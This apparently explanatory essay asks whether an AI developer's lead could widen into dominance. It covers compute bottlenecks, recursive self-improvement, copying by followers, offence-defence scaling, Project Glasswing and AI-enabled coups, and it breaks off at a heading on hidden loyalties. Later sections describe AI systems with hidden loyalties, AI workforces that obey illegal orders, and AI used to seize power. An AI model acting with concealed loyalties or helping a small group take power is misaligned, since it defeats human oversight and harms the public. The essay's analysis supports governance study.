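A laboratory with a million brilliant AI researchers might still have to wait for its experiments to finish. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how much this constrains research. They focus on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily thinking can replace computing in research. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, extra thinking achieves less and less unless the laboratory also gets more chips.

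In Whitfill and Wu's model, the speed of progress depends on the quality of existing algorithms raised to a power *s* and on research effort raised to a power λ. If σ is above 1, effort keeps growing as AI improves, and φ in our equation is *s* + λ. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits effort, and φ is *s*. They consider it fairly implausible that *s* exceeds 1, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without help from AI. So if σ is below 1, a lead in software probably shrinks, and an advantage in chips matters more.

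Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the spending decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably substitutes. Their estimate of σ is 2.58, well above 1.

They then consider that researchers may need experiments close in size to the best models, which have grown enormously. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. Redoing the calculation this way gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking without more experiments produces no progress. The same 27 annual observations therefore support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, depending on whether researchers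 need computing power in general or experiments close to that size.

It is hard to tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. Epoch AI, however, estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate in particular could be badly off.

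Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways round the shortage of computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, and researchers can learn from smaller experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu reply that better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable, so the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can run does not change. They add that learning from small experiments multiplies the number of useful results, but a fixed multiplier does not change whether an intelligence explosion can occur. Eth and Davidson's case is stronger if AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, which nobody has yet measured.

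Training time might also slow AI progress, since the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion more than prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a model ten times larger.

### How close AI research is to speeding itself up

By 2026 there was enough evidence about AI's effect on research to attempt a direct calculation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds up every route by which better algorithms speed up the discovery of further algorithms. The total is an elasticity, the percentage by which discovery speeds up when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and it plays the same role as φ. Below 1, progress fizzles out, and above 1 it accelerates even without more people or chips.

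Better algorithms speed up research mainly by producing more capable models, which make research more effective. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, which corresponds to an *r* of 1. They estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score. On these figures, progress can keep accelerating on its own only if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

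Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Between those models, engineers' estimates of how much AI increased their output rose from roughly no gain to a factor of four. That is an average of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of four is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

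The conclusion is fragile. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% figure. In the later polls, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at 12 times. That would imply about 16% a point if the speed-up came from the same 16 points, but newer models score higher and the polls are weak evidence. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly concludes that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

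An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of a thousand. The total falls only by about half, because the other step needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations growth spurts. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and soon clears the low branches. If leaders mostly have spurts of this kind, followers will have regular chances to catch up.

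An AI that can do more kinds of work can restart a spurt that has run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. If every task is necessary, getting more research from each chip has limited value while people remain the bottleneck. A leader whose AI takes over the last human tasks could therefore speed up sharply, while a rival with more efficient but narrower AI would not. But the model leaves out experiments and training runs, so it cannot show whether the leader would then run short of computing power.

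### How followers catch up

Everything so far assumes that the follower works alone. In reality a follower can learn from the leader in at least five ways.

Published ideas are the easiest for rivals to use. Even a little information can save them a lot of work, because researchers who know that a method works have a better idea of where to look. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it showed a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computing to answer. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek soon built its own reasoning model, R1, copying and improving on American training techniques.

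A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, a method known as distillation. Any company that sells access to its AI gives competitors a source of training data, because they can buy access too. The company can ban distillation and block suspicious accounts, but it cannot easily tell which customers are competitors collecting training data.

Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them, including what failed, which companies rarely publish. Spies and hackers can steal the model itself. A stolen model closes the gap at once, but the thief then needs enough chips to run it and enough skill to build the next one.

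Even a follower that learns nothing secret benefits as the computing needed for a given capability falls. One of the estimates used by Cunningham and colleagues implies that algorithmic progress cuts this requirement by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if the new methods spread, a follower with a ninth of the leader's computing power can match the leader's present model in two years. If the follower's computing power also triples each year, it takes one year.

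Suppose φ is 2 in the earlier equation and the follower also closes the gap by copying at a rate *c*, so that dF/dt = F² + c(L − F), where *L* is the leader's capability and *F* the follower's. The ratio *L*/*F* then shrinks while *F* is below *c* and grows once *F* is above it. Since *F* is also the percentage rate at which the follower would grow on its own, copying at a constant rate reduces the leader's relative advantage when progress is slow, but not when it is fast enough. For followers to keep up during a takeoff, copying must speed up too.

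AI might help followers catch up, because a follower's AI could read every paper, test every rumour and reconstruct a product from its behaviour much faster than people can. But a reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no employee would then hold the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The leader's AI might also be better at defending its computers than the follower's AI is at breaking into them. This argument works only if the leader has automated almost all of its research and trusts the systems that hold its secrets.

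Davidson expects a good deal of copying by default, because a leader loses money by preventing it. AI is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are abroad. An American AI that teaches a German factory to build better robots earns revenue for its owner but leaves the robots, and much of the knowledge, in Germany. If several American companies compete for the contract, the German firm may keep most of the gain. A government could forbid such sales, but its own companies would fear losing customers to Chinese ones.

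Followers can also pool their research. If φ is 2 and the leader has a quarter of the total, three equal rivals that share their research fully behave like one developer with three quarters, and they pull away from the leader. To outgrow everyone else, the leader must start with more than half of the total or keep the others from cooperating.

### How far behind followers have been

In most measurements, followers have trailed the leading models by months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In January 2026 Epoch calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Anthropic more recently estimated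 that the large Chinese developers were six to 12 months behind.

Delays this short suggest that copying works well, but they do not show that leads are safe. The equation also produces a constant delay without any copying, and the capability gap that results from a given delay depends on the speed of progress. METR judged that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. If that is right, a competitor seven months behind Anthropic both before and after the acceleration now trails it by about twice as much on the capability index.

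First place on public tests has also changed hands, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each holding it at some point since 2023. If two developers were on the same curve, the one ahead would stay ahead. These changes therefore mean that differences in money, chips and ideas have so far mattered more than any tendency of a lead to grow over time. But people did most of the research in those years, and the pattern may not hold once AI does most of it.

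Public tests can also miss part of the gap because they compare only released models. A leader that keeps its best system for internal research is further ahead than the scores suggest. And a model trained on another's outputs may do well on familiar tests but be worse at unfamiliar work, including the research needed to overtake the leader. Chinese companies depend on American models, as ChinaTalk described, so they might fall further behind if American companies stopped selling access to their best models.

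### Whether a slow takeoff can produce a large lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a single developer could get far ahead without the very sudden takeoff that many people have assumed is necessary. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses to. Kokotajlo imagines a takeoff that resembles the industrial revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, with steady progress and many competing projects.

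Kokotajlo thinks that technological leads of about 30 years have been enough in the past for one state to dominate others. If history runs 10 times faster, three years contain as much technological change as 30 years used to, and if it runs 100 times faster, about four months do. A project that starts a few months or years ahead might therefore get a decisive lead without any sudden jump, if it stays the same amount of time ahead while everything speeds up. Hoarding its innovations could help it do this.

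The argument's weak point is its assumption that the delay stays constant. If the takeoff makes both research and leaks ten times faster, a three-year lead shrinks to about four months and is worth no more than before. A lead still grows in value if research speeds up more than leaks do. Kokotajlo realised a few months after writing the post that one of its key arguments had an important flaw. He later explained the flaw in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he recommended against including the post in a collection of the year's best work.

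Kokotajlo set out to answer a view often credited to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. On this view, many projects advance together, trade with and steal from one another, and the weaker ones form coalitions against the leader. The wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff* tentatively reconstructs Christiano's reasoning as the claim that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can resist fairly effectively. This is convincing if the runners-up stay almost as capable. With φ below 1 they become more nearly equal to the leader over time, but with φ well above 1 a runner-up that is almost equal in January may be far behind by June.

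Hanson replies that a leader may lose more than it gains by hoarding its innovations. If innovation consists of many small improvements made in many places, as he argued against Yudkowsky, no single project discovers most of them. The leader therefore needs improvements made by others, who may refuse to share if it shares nothing. Kokotajlo's leader could try to avoid this by buying its rivals' technology while refusing to sell its own. That is easier for a company whose rivals publish freely or need its money than for one facing a coalition that has noticed what it is doing.

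Leads may also widen without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND Corporation study, models two groups of countries that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, better AI encourages wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the income from both pays for more hardware. Imitation counteracts this by helping the group that is behind catch up.

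In a simplified version with made-up numbers, imitation alone would shrink both the gap in quality and the gap in use by 20% a year, but each gap also adds 30% of its own size to the other every year. If the two gaps start out equal, both grow by 10% a year, even though neither would grow by itself. If each adds only 10%, both shrink by 10% a year. Sytsma ran simulations across thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, imitation and slow investment brought the groups together, while in others a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. His model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that it obeys, so the simulations show what is possible but not how likely it is.

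### What would show that leads are widening

The most useful single measurement would compare how far followers are behind the leader, in months, with how long capability takes to double. If the delay falls from eight months to six while the doubling time falls from eight months to three, the leader goes from twice the follower's capability to four times. Reports that give only the delay therefore don't show whether the leader's advantage is growing or shrinking. Outsiders would also need to know when a company first used a model internally, since the public release may come much later.

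A second set of measurements concerns φ itself. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to disclose how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold over six months, but the implications are hard to judge without knowing the starting share. A company could learn more about bottlenecks by giving different teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would help very little, computing power is the constraint and leads in software should fade.

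Sytsma recommends also tracking the feedback loops outside the laboratory, including how fast each side adopts AI, how much it invests in hardware, and how much its models improve from being used. Any of these could be rising at the leader while test scores still look close. His simulations also suggest that followers should respond before the gap is large. Early action was much more effective than late action, and once an intelligence explosion was driving the divergence, intervention generally did little to stop it.

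## How a technical lead turns into power over rivals

A developer can be a year ahead in AI research and still have no power over anyone. The lead gives it power over rivals only when its software produces something they cannot resist, such as a much larger economy, a stronger army or control of their computers. Every route to that power includes steps that take time in the physical world or need other people's cooperation, and rivals can use the delay to respond.

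### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Forethought).

A state that uses such an advantage may create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that did little except keep the peace.

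Bostrom finds a good singleton attractive because it could end arms races and stop a wasteful scramble for resources in space. But nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. Today, a badly run state may fall behind its neighbours, its people may emigrate, and the example of freer countries may inspire a revolution. With good enough surveillance, a singleton might also last forever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

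The nearest historical case to a decisive advantage is the United States just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. In an online discussion led by Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, one reader suggested that America could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so the loss of a few more cities would probably have given it a reason to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle this, but the exchange shows why a monopoly on the best weapon may not be enough when its owner has only a few of them. Grace added that a small group within the American project would have found domination much harder than the country as a whole would have.

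### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought considers whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage peacefully, by growing faster than everyone else. If AI automated both mental and physical work, a country could use its output to create more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then accelerate, and a large economy would widen its lead over a smaller one.

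Trade complicates this, because the other countries could combine their output just as followers can pool their research. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of winning. The United States produces about a quarter, and together with its allies it already produces more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take America's to about 70%. (A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, going from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%.)

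Construction is the slow step, because an AI might design a better robot factory in a day, but somebody still has to build it. Davidson works through the case of a company that owns $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before its rivals catch up. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion by then, more than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. Davidson estimated that soon after human-level AI, capital would double closer to once a year, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion. He later thought faster doubling more plausible, because a software intelligence explosion might already have given the company much better AI.

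The leader also needs partners. Many countries carry out essential steps in making advanced chips, and America would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch equipment maker ASML knows before it could make them alone. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. Because the cut is equal, a leader with more than half of the world's output would keep its share, and it could threaten to end trade to win favourable terms. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. But it would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales that spread its technology, which Davidson thinks would take a large, well-coordinated effort.

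A coalition might find that effort hard to sustain. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together anyway.

A temporary lead could become permanent in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so nearly all of it can only be captured beyond Earth. A country that briefly had 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system would keep that share after its rivals caught up technologically, assuming they did not interfere. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis. A LessWrong commenter on the essay also sets aside such interference, arguing that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone, provided nobody attacked it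 or imposed a strong embargo.

In the discussion that Grace led, Paul Christiano considered a firm with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive. Such a firm would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal theirs.

### Turning better AI into better weapons

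A military lead would make confiscation harder, but the leader would also need time to manufacture weapons in large numbers, test them and teach its forces to use them. Against a nuclear power, it would have to prevent retaliation as well by destroying or intercepting nearly every warhead, since a defence that stops 95% of 200 warheads still lets ten through.

Testing may be the hardest part. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to shoot down ballistic missiles. Jon Lindsay retells his objections in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, and the enemy could change how its missiles and decoys behaved on the day. Military programmers usually made software reliable by fixing it in the field, sometimes flying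 to a ship by helicopter to do so, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for this. A superintelligence would presumably write better software than Parnas's colleagues could, but it too would lack data on decoys it had never seen.

Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, argues more generally that AI is less suited to war than to business. It does well in business because firms have plentiful data, many chances to practise and courts that enforce contracts. War is rare and confusing, and no court governs it. New technology also depends on supporting systems. Cars replaced horses only once there were roads, fuel stations and repair shops, and an army that automates will likewise need more people and organisation to support its machines. Its opponents will adapt too. A swarm of AI drones might quickly defeat a present-day infantry company, but by the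 time such swarms exist, the company will probably fight differently.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, adds that machines can observe and shoot but cannot supply the judgement about goals and values that directs a war. He also puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041 at about zero, which looks overconfident after the progress of 2026. His account of war can hold even if that forecast is wrong. A leader's generals could supply the goals while a much more capable AI worked out how to achieve them, but the leader would still have to build the weapons and find out whether they worked.

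Cyber operations need the least physical construction. The leader can copy software instantly and could in principle strike many targets on the day its AI became good enough. But victims can repair computers, and soldiers can fight without some of them. To gain lasting control, the leader must follow the attack with physical force or with demands that its rivals accept.

### Why capability is not the same as power

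In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case against sudden dominance. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing methods, building useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to trail capability by decades because institutions and regulators move slowly. However capable a system is under suitable conditions, its power depends on what people let it control.

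*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society. Many of the links are outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving itself. For example, if a model becomes ten times better at designing drugs, those drugs must still be tested on patients in clinical trials.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that slow effects at first do not show that AI will stay like earlier technologies. The average speed of adoption also matters more for living standards than for dominance, since a leader seeking dominance may need only one adopter, such as its own army, and a frightened government can waive its rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most convincing about economic growth, which needs millions of people to change how they work, and weakest about cyber attacks, because an attacker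 does not need the target's permission.

### How growing investment changes attack and defence

Whether a leader can break into a rival's systems depends partly on the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) expresses the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment, *A*, and the defender's, *D*. One measure of the balance is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that achieves a given level of success. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the measure is one third. A higher figure means an easier attack.

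Garfinkel and Dafoe show why this ratio can change with the level of spending, though older definitions often assumed it was constant. A wall along half a border is of little use because attackers can go round it, so extending it to the whole border much more than doubles its value. In 1940 Germany exploited the gap where France had not extended the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

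Software can behave similarly. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws left for the attacker to use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
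| 99% | 1 |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because it finds more flaws that the defender has missed. Later, the defender has fixed nearly all of them, and the attacker has few left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They think it may also apply to defence against drone swarms but probably not to missile defence, so a leader could not count on higher spending to neutralise a rival's nuclear missiles.

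The defender needs nearly complete coverage. Even at 99%, the attacker in this example has a 63% chance of finding at least one usable flaw, and one may be enough. At 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%.

A lead matters even when high investment favours defence. Suppose each side's software has 100 flaws, and each side patches the flaws it finds in its own. If the leader finds 99% of flaws and its rival finds 50%, the leader has on average about 50 usable flaws in the rival's software, while the rival has half a flaw in the leader's. If the rival also reached 99%, the leader would have only about one. The most reliable way to limit the leader's power over other people's computers may therefore be to help everyone else defend theirs.

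Poorer defenders may never reach the favourable result. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that it assumes defenders invest. Leading technology companies can be expected to do so, but if an organisation spends nothing, any investment by an attacker gives the attacker an advantage.

AI defences may also create new weaknesses. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who use AI partly to erode the defender's AI, so the more the defender relies on AI, the more an attacker gains from each unit of its own investment. The defender's early advantage can then shrink as its spending grows, nearly the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. Which model fits better depends on whether defensive AI mostly fixes flaws permanently or mostly protects systems that remain flawed, in which case attackers may learn to fool it.

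A lead in AI may give less protection in biology. A very capable AI might not easily find cures for toxic agents that somebody developed with a weaker one, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The leader also loses its performance advantage if progress in a field approaches a ceiling, and its safety then depends on whether the technology inherently favours attack.

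Even for cyber operations alone, there may be no single answer to who benefits from AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to refer to the likelihood of attack, the cost, the damage and the scope for coercion. These can move in different directions. For instance, AI could make attacks rarer but more harmful.

### What Project Glasswing and Daybreak did

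In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before attackers had comparable AI.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than by how fast they could be found. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had confirmed patches for 97 of the flaws, or about 6%. The programme was less than two months old, so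 the share may have risen a good deal since.

The example above assumed that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If both sides still find 90% of the 100 flaws but the defender fixes only 6% of those it finds, the attacker has about 85 usable flaws instead of nine.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) supports spending more on repair. In its model, the defender chooses how much to invest in finding flaws and in responding to break-ins, and the attacker then decides how hard to try. When attacks were cheapest, the best policy put all additional money into response, making repair 2.4 times as fast. At somewhat higher attack costs, the best policy was to invest in both. At the point where the defender could deter attack altogether, combining the two cost about a quarter less than improving discovery alone. Faster repair also shortened break-ins that the defender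 could not deter. If AI makes attacks cheap, hiring people to install patches may do more good than finding another 10,000 flaws.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier welcomes the programme's discoveries but denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. He also complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims. If he is right about other models, the partners' head start was small from the beginning.

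Otherwise, how long the advantage lasted depended on how soon others obtained a comparable model. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag of freely downloadable models on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Counting from early April, that would end the advantage between August and early November, or sooner if a rival company released a comparable model without similar restrictions. Organisations that joined later had less time. Anthropic announced about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and they had only about two months left if the lag was four months.

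Anthropic chose who could join its restricted cybersecurity AI program. It worked with the American government, the security industry and open-source maintainers before expanding the program, but new members had to meet criteria that Anthropic had set (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Hospitals and foreign governments outside the group had no vote on who should get protection first.

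When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced cyber requests. The company planned to widen access and loosen those safeguards through its own programme, Daybreak, so it also decides which defenders are trustworthy enough for that access.

### How rivals can respond

A state that fears a rival's lead can act before that lead becomes decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, others would sabotage its project. They could start with espionage and covert interference, then openly attack data centres if those failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects sabotage has less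 reason to seek dominance.

The threat works only if rivals can see what the leader is doing. Satellites can spot a data centre but not a better algorithm, and in a fast takeoff only weeks might pass between the first clear warning and a decisive lead. False alarms are also dangerous. Suppose a government rates living under a rival's domination as a loss of 100 and war as a loss of 60, and thinks that sabotage carries a 30% risk of war. The expected loss from sabotage is then 18. If sabotage were certain to work, the government would choose it whenever it put the chance of domination above 18%. If sabotage worked half the time, the threshold would be 36%, and an anxious government could reach either estimate by mistake.

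Theft is less provocative, because the victim may not notice it. But a stolen model helps most in a state that already has chips, factories and an army, because stealing the model does not provide them.

The remaining choice is to bargain. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, proposes a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. The United States would give China access to algorithms and give Chinese companies time to get near the frontier. In return, both countries would accept a slowdown and inspections covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power. Some Chinese data centres would go to Canada and some American ones to Mongolia, where each country could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated.

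In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan's terms create a dilemma. Washington is most likely to reject the concessions that would attract Beijing, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Both governments could fear disaster and still disagree about which of them should be ahead.

Shared fear that a race would destroy everything might still make a settlement possible. Suppose the two governments are dividing 100 units of future influence, and the winner of a race would take everything. Washington puts its chance of winning at 70%, and Beijing puts its own at 50%. Neither will accept less than it expects from racing, and their demands add up to 120, so no deal satisfies both. If both thought a race had a 20% chance of destroying everything, their demands would fall to 56 and 40, and they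 could agree. At 10%, the demands would be 63 and 45, which add up to 108, so they still couldn't agree. Plan A therefore depends on both governments being very worried. Friedman doubts that Chinese leaders would react this way even if they fully understood the risk, because they might prefer weaker AI under their own control.

Agreements are also hard to enforce, because inspectors can discover that a state has broken one but cannot give it a reason to comply once its relative strength has changed. Friedman also thinks that vulnerable data centres would make a crisis worse. Nuclear submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas a government that expects to lose its data centres has a reason to attack before that happens.

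The scenario puts the chance of Plan A happening at 3–15%, a range of individual estimates, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years at 48%. Even with those odds, the plan might be better than racing. But Friedman's alternative requires less of both governments, starting with crisis hotlines, notifications, limited inspections of declared civilian sites and concessions that either side can reverse.

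### Restricting access or spreading it

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, sees a trade-off between restricting advanced AI and distributing it widely in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Restricting it to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder, but gives those few an advantage over everyone else. Wide distribution gives citizens, journalists and smaller countries the means to defend themselves, but also gives criminals the same tools.

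He favours different policies for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more in the long run, because cheap programming makes flaws easier to fix and a small charity could afford a virtual security team working day and night. Attackers may adopt AI sooner, so he wants to speed up defenders at least as much as to block attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he would restrict models to gain time for better disease detection, faster vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

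A company can offer its model widely without letting people use it anonymously. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer deciding whether to use an American model for an attack. The officer may as well try if the worst outcome is a refusal, but trying is much riskier if the company might detect the attempt and expose the whole plan. This safeguard depends on the company continuing to run the model on its own computers, so it would not work for a model that anyone can download.

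Barak also argues that AI reliable enough for national security or for training its successor should be reliable enough for the public, given suitable safeguards. This goes too far, because a closed laboratory can screen its few users, while a public service has to withstand every malicious customer. But he is right that failures are harder to notice when AI is used in secret, and a company that restricts its best models can still use them itself.

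Glasswing is a mild form of restriction, because the advantage fades as other models catch up. It would be much more worrying if companies and governments permanently kept their best systems to themselves. That could also make it easier for a small group to seize power at home. Barak sketches how such a policy might begin. After a terrorist attack carried out with AI, the American government panics and bars new models from general release. Only the laboratories and the security agencies still use the best systems, and rumours spread about what those systems can do. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike before the lead disappears.

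## How a small group could seize power with AI

Even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers have to fire when ordered, officials have to carry out decrees, and engineers have to keep the power stations running. Any of them may refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. Leaders inside a democracy or a company that leads in AI also depend on other people, and AI might let a few people at the top act without everyone else's cooperation.

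Suppose a seizure of power needs 50 commanders, each of whom has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is about 0.5%. If AI systems that always obey replace 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five comply is 59%. (The numbers are made up.)

Military commanders watch one another, so political scientists model coups as coordination games, as *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* notes. Officers have good reason to join a coup they expect to succeed and to oppose one they expect to fail. A few battalions have sometimes toppled a government because the rest of the army stood aside. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That protection also depends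 on a usurper needing many people.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how AI could weaken this check. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. The main threat it describes comes from heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces that openly obey one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

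### AI workforces loyal to one leader

A government could end up with an army or civil service of AI systems that obey one person, even if nobody planned a coup. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so asking for robots that follow his orders sounds reasonable. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots would obey an illegal order in some circumstances.

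Something similar could happen in a company. Engineers propose that a new AI system should refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, and managers reject the idea because it would reduce productivity. The system will then help with anything legal, including steps that later make a coup possible.

Loyal AI could also help an elected leader dismantle democracy gradually. Governments have many legal powers that they use sparingly for lack of staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce neglected laws only against opponents. Replacing officials with AI would also remove people who might refuse orders or alert the public. This matters most in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

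A successful usurper could then replace his own allies with AI. Dictators today have to keep generals and party bosses content, because those people can remove them. A ruler whose AI did their work would have less to fear from them, so his rule could be unusually stable.

### Hidden loyalties

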